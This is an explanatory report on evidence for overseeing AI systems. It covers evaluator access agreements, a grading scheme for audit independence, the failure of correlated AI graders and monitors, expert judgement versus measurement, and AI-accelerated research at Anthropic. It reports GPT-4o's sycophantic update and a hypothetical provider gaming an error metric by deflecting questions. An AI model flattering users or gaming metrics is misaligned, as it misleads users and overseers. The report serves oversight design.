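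These terms give evaluators more freedom to publish than earlier ones did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Similarly, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of part of its August risk report or redacted any part of the review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR published the review on 20 October 2026, but the reviewers had taken on the work before Anthropic announced the new terms.

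Giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, for which the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the company's own report. METR then saw much more for its study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they cannot check the reasoning that depends on the missing evidence.

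The public also has to judge the evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read a report and reach their own view, which would make it harder for a company to choose an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, also thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of these claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks evaluators would do more good by producing new evidence. The agreements with OpenAI allow some of this. For example, Transluce can run its own tests on the models it receives.

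Employees' statements are harder to use as evidence. Mowshowitz quotes a condition that lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings but also gives the company some control over evidence about how its safety procedures work in practice.

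None of these terms lets an evaluator stop a model. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot withdraw. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem, because Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so it can use evidence that the public never sees.

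Access can also shrink. In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and said it might not be able to reach firm conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's right to complain publicly does not restore the access, but it keeps readers from mistaking an incomplete investigation for a clean result.

### Grading the independence of an audit

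Gyges also objects that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Auditing rules usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question, and some guidance does not define it at all. For example, a 2026 British toolkit for public-sector AI recommends tests by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be.

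In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have falsified the evidence. They developed the scheme for AI agents, but most of it can also apply to simpler systems. The table gives their grades for control and evidence.

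| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What falsification the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | None; the evidence is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Changes by the AI system, because the provider controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | Later changes by anyone, because an outside witness holds fingerprints of the records |
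| 3 | A body that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Fabrication at the outset, because protected hardware certifies how the software produced the record |

Arrangements can fall between the grades. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which makes it more independent than a paid auditor. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for access, so Transluce falls short of grade 3.

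The remaining grade concerns what the paper calls the substrate, meaning the model, tools, safeguards and hosting on which an AI system depends. It matters when the auditor uses AI too. Suppose an automated grader misses 10 per cent of the assistant's serious errors, or 3 out of 30 a month, and the agency adds a second grader that is just as good. If each grader misses an error with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is

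p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two graders' misses are unrelated, both graders will miss the same 1 per cent of errors, or about one every three months. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5 per cent, or between one and two a month, and with a correlation of 1, the second grader will catch no errors that the first misses.

Adding more graders does not solve this. By the same correction as for reworded test questions, n graders with correlation ρ between them count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred graders count as fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine models from seven families provided only about two independent votes, so changing supplier may help less than expected. A person who checks the answer against the rules shares none of the assistant's software, though people and models may still find the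 same cases difficult.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If the benefits agency's internal auditors use the assistant's own model as a grader and rely on logs that the provider controls, the audit gets 1 for control, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. Having staff recheck the most important answers would raise the overall grade to 1. To reach 2, the agency would need both an outside auditor and an outside witness holding fingerprints of the log.

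The paper also models a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, carried out with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs. In the model, this audit reports only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. The paper assumes that nine-tenths of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, and that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Because these numbers are assumed, the result illustrates the danger of shared technology but does not estimate how real audits perform.

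A record can also earn a high grade and still be incomplete. The paper describes a system that took fingerprints of web pages but stopped reading each page at about 8.4 million bytes. For 74 addresses, it may have recorded only the first part of the page. Each fingerprint was accurate for what the system had read but did not cover anything past that limit. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state whether each important observation was completed, which population it came from, and what they left out. For the benefits agency, this could be as simple as noting that a month's sample excludes telephone enquiries.

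### An evidence request for the assistant

The agency's internal auditors could use the following request. Its thresholds are based on the assistant's usual rate of ordinary errors and a limit of 30 serious errors a month. If any threshold is crossed, the matter goes to a named official who can restrict the assistant or switch it off.

| Artefact | Level of detail | Frequency | Trigger for escalation | Holder |
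|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Number of questions, answers and serious errors; source of the questions; scoring rule; upper bound; excluded runs | Before launch and before each change of model | More serious errors than the test plan allowed in advance | Provider |
| Replay of past enquiries | Forecast rate of serious errors, with a sample of the grader's decisions checked by staff | Before each change of model | Forecast above 20 serious errors a month, which leaves room for an error of half as much again | Agency holds the enquiries; provider supplies the new model |
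| Log | Complete file on each case that the auditors choose | Five cases a month, each within 72 hours; fingerprint of the whole log sent to an outside witness daily | Any file that is late or incomplete, or a fingerprint that does not match | Agency; provider for model versions |
| Incident record | Harm, cause, remedy and number of other people affected | At once for a lost entitlement; otherwise monthly | One lost entitlement, or more than 30 people given a seriously harmful answer in a month | Agency |
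| Continuous monitoring | Staff marks for 2,000 random answers; confirmed errors among the answers flagged by the grader | Monthly | 34 ordinary or two serious errors in the sample, or 43 confirmed serious errors among the flagged answers | Agency |
| Notice of changes | Old and new versions of the model, instructions and guidance pages | Before each change takes effect | Any change found in the log without a notice | Provider for the model; agency for the guidance |
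| List of withheld evidence | Each refusal or redaction, the reason, and the conclusion it affects | With every delivery | A gap that prevents a conclusion about serious errors | Whoever withholds the evidence |

Five randomly chosen log files a month make 60 a year, just above the 59 complete files needed to conclude that the share of cases the agency cannot reconstruct is below 5 per cent. This conclusion holds only if the agency's record-keeping did not change during the year.

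Before signing, the agency should put the provider's part of this request into the contract, along with the right to keep using the old model until the test and replay results for a new one arrive. The official who receives an escalation should answer in writing within a fixed time, even if she decides to do nothing. The auditors can then take an unanswered warning, or a decision they think is wrong, to the agency's board.

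## How reliable expert judgement is

The auditors' request sets thresholds for when the official should look into a problem, but she still has to decide what to do about it. She may ask qualified people, who can form their judgement in several ways.

A panel can review cases. For example, three welfare advisers might read 50 of the assistant's conversations and discuss whether each claimant got sound advice. A specialist, such as a red-teamer, can probe the system and follow up whatever looks promising. A committee can decide whether a risk is acceptable. The agency's board, for instance, might hear that a new model will probably make 25 serious errors a month and have to choose whether to launch it. The panel and the specialist can be right or wrong about the facts, but the board's decision also depends on how much harm it is willing to accept, and there is no correct answer against which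 to check that part.

### When judgement becomes measurement

When clinicians score a chatbot's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, it is hard to say whether they are using expert judgement or applying a formula. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics written by 262 physicians for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or for explaining a treatment clearly. The points are simply added up, but the scorer must first judge whether the explanation is clear.

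Clinicians' scores for an AI system's answers count as a measurement when someone else could repeat the scoring and estimate its error. A single doctor's "8 out of 10" doesn't meet that standard, so it is still an opinion. To meet it, clinicians should score answers without knowing which system wrote them or what scores their colleagues gave. At least two clinicians should score the same answers, and some answers should go back to the same clinician weeks later to be scored again. The results should also state how closely the scores agreed.

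HealthBench uses a language model to grade answers. OpenAI compared the model's grades with physicians' grades on a set of especially important criteria, grouped into seven themes. In five of the themes, the model agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician did. This supports using the model as a grader, but it also means that the physicians often disagreed with one another.

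The usual way to report agreement can hide such disagreement when failures are rare. Suppose two advisers mark the same 1,000 answers and each finds ten serious errors, but only two answers are on both lists. They agree on 984 answers, or 98.4 per cent. Two people who each flagged 1 per cent of the answers at random would agree on 98.02 per cent. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

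Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For these advisers it is 0.0038/0.0198, or about 0.19. They disagree about most of the serious errors, which an overseer would not guess from the 98.4 per cent agreement figure alone.

### How far specialists agree

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared finished work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, without knowing which came from a model and which from a person. Two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time.

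Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), in which three psychiatrists marked chatbot replies with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. Interviews suggested that they had coherent but incompatible ideas of a good reply. For example, one approach put immediate safety first, while another gave more weight to keeping the person engaged. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, but averaging their marks would have hidden a disagreement that needed to be resolved.

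Committees can be inconsistent too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 882 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees made different decisions on 23 per cent of them. Chance would have produced about 35 per cent, but each committee would still have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer that convenes one safety committee, once, cannot tell how often a second committee would have reached the same decision.

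### Bias and inconsistency

Disagreement between experts is only one source of error. Suppose five advisers each read the same batch of answers, which contains 20 serious errors, and report 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38. On average they report 30, so they have a bias of 10. They also differ from one another, and the variance of their figures, a measure of this spread, is 32. The two add up to the average squared error:

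average squared error = bias² + variance = 100 + 32 = 132

Averaging the five figures removes the effect of the spread, but the result is still 10 too high. Adding more advisers with the same training would not correct this error.

The agency can detect inconsistency by giving the same cases to several people, even if it does not know the correct answers. To detect bias, it needs cases where it knows the correct answer. If all five advisers had learned the appeal deadline from the old guidance page, they would all wrongly accept "three months" as correct, and their kappa would still be 1.

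Organisations tend to underestimate inconsistency because they seldom give two people the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe an insurance company that did. Its executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

### Experts against fixed rules

One of the best-established findings about expert judgement is that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts, partly because experts are inconsistent. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by clinicians, who weigh the facts about a person in their heads, with predictions by statistical rules, which combine the facts using a formula. He found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, covering outcomes such as success in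 training and reoffending after release from prison. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviews 136 studies in which experts and a fixed procedure predicted the same kind of outcome in health or human behaviour. The procedures were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the procedures were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts were in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did no better against the procedures than less experienced ones, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

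In 1996, Grove and Meehl counted eight studies, out of the 136, in which the experts clearly did better than the rule. The eight were not concentrated in any one field or profession. Grove and Meehl thought some of these results were due to chance, and that in others the experts had been given information the rule lacked.

Meehl had already described a case in which someone with extra information should overrule a rule. The rule predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows that he broke his leg this morning. But *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that clinicians who are free to overrule a rule find too many exceptions, and more of their changes are wrong than right.

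A study by Lewis Goldberg (1970) suggests that inconsistency is one cause of error in expert judgement. Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Each formula was based only on the psychologist's own judgements, but it applied the same rule to every patient.

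These comparisons have limits when applied to AI. Both a rule and any study comparing it with experts need past cases with known outcomes. The benefits agency could use its thousands of marked answers to test a rule, such as flagging every reply whose deadline differs from the current guidance. Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes on which to test a rule or an expert. The rules in this research also often depended on facts that experts had collected or rated, so experts were still needed even when a rule combined the evidence better.

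### When intuition can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement. Gary Klein had studied people who make good judgements quickly, such as fire commanders who size up a burning building in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on two conditions for reliable intuitive judgement. What the expert can observe must be stably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

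Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or predict political events years ahead do not, because the links between the signs they can observe and later outcomes are too weak. An expert's confidence can't be used to tell whether their judgement is reliable, since people can feel equally sure in either situation.

| Form of AI review | Stable links? | Practice with prompt, clear feedback? |
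|---|---|---|
| Advisers read answers about benefits | Yes, where a written rule settles the matter; less so when they guess how a claimant will understand an answer | Only if somebody later tells them which of their marks were wrong |
| A specialist tries to get past a model's safeguards | Partly, since a trick that works on one model may fail on the next | Yes when an attack succeeds; after a failure she does not learn whether another attack would have worked |
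| A committee judges the risk of a catastrophe | Unknown, because no such catastrophe has happened | No |

New models weaken both conditions. A reviewer who has learned to spot errors by clumsy wording will miss them in a model that writes well, and she may stay confident in her judgement after it has become less reliable.

Experts can also know a task well without getting feedback on their judgements about it. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer. The slowdown means little now because the tools dated from early 2025. The developers' mistake is still instructive, because they could never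 see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

### Weighting experts by their record

If experts differ in skill, an overseer can test them before she relies on them. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. For each unknown quantity, the organiser asks every expert for a low figure with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle figure, and a high figure with a 5 per cent chance of being too low. Some of the questions are seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For example, the agency could ask how many ordinary errors its staff found in last March's sample, or how many complaints arrived in June.

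Each expert gets two scores from the seed questions. The calibration score measures how well her ranges match the true answers. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get results at least as far from the expected pattern. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by saying that almost anything is possible. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

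Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions before the agency changes its model, and also give the probability that the new model will make more than 30 serious errors a month. The cut-off for calibration is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers inside her range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight | Probability of more than 30 serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 82 per cent | 70 per cent |
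| B | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 | 5 per cent |
| C | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 18 per cent | 60 per cent |

The calibration scores assume that the true answers fall evenly on both sides of each expert's middle figure. Expert B sounds the most certain and gives narrow ranges, but six of the ten true answers fall outside those ranges. With equal weights, the three experts' combined probability is 45 per cent. Cooke's weights raise it to about 68 per cent (0.82 × 70 + 0.18 × 60), so the agency would then expect to exceed its tolerance.

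Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies, using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the results. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and information. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the questions used for checking was slightly worse than with equal weights.

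The method depends on seed questions that resemble the real question. Experts who are good at predicting complaints may also be good at predicting serious errors in the same service, but it is much less clear that experts who are good at predicting benchmark scores can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Judging whether AI has sped up AI research

In a recent case, experts decided a question that measurement could only partly answer. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress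 in one year as it would normally make in two. For the second, AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Researchers' own impressions were weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. An overseer can likewise judge a claim separately from the argument for it.

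Experiments had become harder to run as well. In a follow-up to METR's experiment with developers, 30 to 50 per cent of them held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI probably helped most, and its estimate of how much AI helped was likely too low. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

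METR could use Anthropic's internal data for its assessment of the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data included training metrics, computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

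The main public measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from Lorica's account and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace | 1.9 times (interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
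| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's view of their own speed-up, from informal polls | 12 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of assumptions matters more, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not draw its conclusion from the benchmarks alone. It relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team was not unanimous.

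It was even harder to say how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase, but this was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace had doubled and METR's estimate was right, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

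The staff's figure of 12 and METR's figure of 2 can be compatible because they measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) connects them with a simple model in which progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to speed up four to nine times (the square of two to three). New ideas also become harder to find, which might raise the figure to about ten. This is close to what staff reported, but the match is weak confirmation because the polls were very informal and other plausible assumptions would give a different figure.

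Experts also disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had since crossed it.

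Part of the difficulty is that the policy and METR compare current progress with different baselines. The policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that included a fairly slow stretch. A pace that is twice METR's baseline could therefore be less than twice the policy's.

Anthropic settled the matter differently, stating on 10 November in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other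 is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectation makes sense because benchmarks reveal faster research only after it has produced better models, so a company that waits for them will act late. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after the fact. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a trend. The filing does not specify the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

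These judgements also have little track record, because nobody had measured this kind of acceleration before and so neither team had practised on similar cases. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one possible source of bias, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

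Cooke's seed questions could supply some of the missing record. Before each new model finishes training, researchers at both organisations could write down ranges for its benchmark scores and the date it will be ready, and they would know the answers within months. They could publish how often the true values fell inside their ranges without publishing the values themselves. This would tell competitors little and give readers some basis for trusting a judgement whose evidence they cannot see.

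## Should measured evidence outrank expert judgement?

Suppose the agency's provider offers a new model that makes no serious errors on the agency's 30,000-question test. Three experienced welfare advisers who have tried it want to keep the old model because they think the new one sounds too sure of itself in complicated cases. If measured evidence outranks expert judgement, the official who decides on the change should approve the new model.

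### The argument for measurement

The argument for putting measurement first has four premises:

1. What matters in a probabilistic system is how often it fails.
2. Reading cases cannot reveal a low failure rate.
3. Other people can check measured evidence.
4. Experts are inconsistent.

The benefits assistant illustrates the second premise. If it makes 1 serious error in 10,000 answers, a panel that reads 200 random answers has about a 2 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^200) of seeing one. Even at ten times that error rate, the panel would probably see none.

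On the third premise, anyone who doubts a count of errors can check it by marking the same answers again, which they can't do with an adviser's impression. Decades of research support the fourth premise. In those studies, fixed rules usually predicted at least as well as experts.

If the premises are true, the official should trust a count over an impression when the two conflict about how often a system fails. But the three advisers object to something the test did not count, and have not disputed the rate of serious errors. To overrule them, the official also has to assume that the test covered everything that matters.

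### Severity and fairness

A failure rate counts all failures of one kind equally. Suppose one assistant makes 30 serious errors a month, and each makes someone lose a month's rent support. Another makes 12, of which nine make someone lose a month's rent support and three make someone lose their home. The second has the lower failure rate, but many people would prefer the first.

A defender of measurement can reply that the agency should count each kind of harm separately and give it a weight. If losing a home counts as five times as bad as losing a month's support, the second assistant has a harm score of 9 + 3 × 5 = 24, which is better than the first assistant's 30. If it counts as ten times as bad, the second assistant scores 39 and is worse. Counting shows that the choice between them depends on the weight, but somebody still has to judge what the weight should be.

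Fairness also depends partly on rates. Suppose 15 of the assistant's 30 serious errors a month affect people who write in limited English, who send only 15,000 of the 300,000 enquiries. Their error rate is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 19,000 for everyone else. The overall rate does not show this difference, and a panel reading a few hundred answers would almost certainly miss it, so more measurement is needed here.

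The difficulty comes when two reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose the agency also uses a program to pick claims for investigation. In both groups below, it flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 90 |
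| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 67 per cent | 47 per cent |

The program makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which meets one standard of fairness. But a flagged person in group B is much less likely to have made a wrong claim than one in group A, so the program fails another standard. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI that supports medical and other high-stakes decisions, cites a proof that common fairness criteria cannot all be met when the underlying rates differ between groups. The agency cannot determine which criterion to give up by collecting more data.

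### Searching and sampling

Experts usually choose which cases to read. An adviser who knew that the time limit for appeals had changed on 1 September would have asked the assistant about it first. Suppose 250 claimants asked about the limit that month and the assistant gave 240 of them the old one. A single question from the adviser would have had a 96 per cent chance of exposing the fault, compared with 15 per cent for a random sample of 200 answers.

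Experts can therefore find rare failures, often with far less effort than a random sample would take, and the second premise is wrong if it means they cannot. But the agency cannot tell from the adviser's question whether the fault reached 240 people or 24,000. It has to search its log to find out.

If she found nothing, that would also mean little unless the agency had first tested her on a copy of the assistant with known faults.

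### Control of the record

Other people can check a measurement only if they can see an honest record, and the organisation under scrutiny often keeps that record and may choose which results to hand over. If a provider's assistant only just meets the tolerance and the provider secretly runs the 30,000-question test 20 times, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one run without a serious error. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

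Expert reviewers have the same problem, because they usually depend on the same organisation for documents, interviews and access. A number at least gives outsiders something definite to test. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a program from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had passed internal benchmarks, but when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Epic later revised it.

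The outsiders succeeded because they had their own data. The third premise therefore holds for evidence that the overseer can sample or reproduce independently, but much less well for a percentage in a supplier's brochure.

### Reducing disagreement

Organisations can make experts more consistent by having several of them judge the same case independently and averaging their marks. How many they need depends on how far single experts agree. If ρ is the share of the variation in one expert's marks that reflects real differences between the cases, the share for the average of k experts is

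kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When psychiatrists marked chatbot replies on mental health, ρ ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Raising the share to 0.8, a common standard for reliable marks, would take ten psychiatrists for the aspects on which they agreed most and 42 for those on which they agreed least. These numbers would be enough only if the disagreements were random, because averaging does not settle a dispute about what a good reply is.

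This weakens the fourth premise but also partly supports the argument. When experts mark independently under a shared rubric and someone calculates how far they agree, their judgement becomes part of a measurement. The remaining dispute is about how much weight to give judgement that isn't collected this way, such as the three advisers' dislike of the new model.

### What judgement has to supply

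Before failures can be counted, somebody has to decide what to count, what makes a failure harmful and how much harm is too much. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". For the assistant, somebody had to classify a wrong appeal deadline as a serious error and an outdated telephone number as an ordinary one. But an outdated number may be a serious error for a claimant who is fleeing a violent partner and needs help that night.

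Such choices can change the result more than the data do. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a program on records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, and varied the score above which it flagged a patient. Up to 49.1 per cent of its decisions changed. The program ranked patients by risk equally well throughout, so its accuracy score did not reflect these changes.

New kinds of failure are harder still to detect through measurement, because nobody has a measure for them yet. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company relied on its usual tests, which the update had passed, and on a comparison with the old version, in which users seemed to like the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after its release because the model flattered users and encouraged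 their doubts, anger and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had made the wrong decision and that none of its pre-release tests had tracked this behaviour.

This one case shows how a favourable count can outrank a warning about something that nobody counted. It does not prove that testers' hunches are usually right, because OpenAI had no reason to write about hunches that proved wrong. The advisers' complaint about the new benefits model may also concern something that nobody counted. Instead of choosing between the complaint and the test, the official could ask staff to mark 500 answers to complicated questions for unwarranted certainty, with the old and new models' answers mixed together and unlabelled. The complaint would determine what staff look for, and their marks would show how large the problem is.

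### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

Part of the trouble with GPT-4o arose because OpenAI had turned a measure of quality into a training goal, using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. People usually give a thumbs-up to a helpful answer, so the ratings partly reflect quality, but people also like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believed that its changes had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

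This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once people are under pressure to improve the measure, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the benefits agency pays its provider a bonus for reducing ordinary errors. The provider could have the assistant reply "please speak to an adviser" to a third of all questions. If errors are spread evenly, they would fall from 3,000 a month to 2,000, and 100,000 claimants would get no answer. The error count would be correct, but its fall would not mean that the service had improved.

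The streetlight effect is the tendency to measure what is easy to measure. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Unlike Goodhart's law, it can mislead an organisation even when nobody is under pressure to meet a target. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the example of a program that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted who would cost most, because spending is easy to find in the records. Black patients often had less access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the resulting disparity and calculated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that removing it would raise Black patients' share of those selected from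 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Workshop participants named both effects as major obstacles to monitoring. The agency can limit the first by pairing measures where improving one tends to worsen the other, such as errors and unanswered questions. To address the second, it has to ask people who know the claimants what the existing measures leave out. Both remedies need judgement, though a later measurement can test whether they worked.

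### Triggers that call in an expert

The agency can combine the two kinds of evidence by using measurements to trigger expert review and letting the experts decide what to do. It already does this for single answers, where staff read the ones the grader flags, and for the whole service, where the matter goes to the official if a month's sample contains 34 ordinary errors.

The main advantage is that it saves staff time. At five minutes each, staff would need 25,000 hours to read all 300,000 answers in a month. Reading the roughly 3,000 flagged ones takes about 250 hours, even though most are false alarms. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent US guidance for bank examiners, distinguishes people who approve an output before anyone uses it from people who watch a system and can step in. A service as busy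 as the assistant can have people approve only a few answers before they are used.

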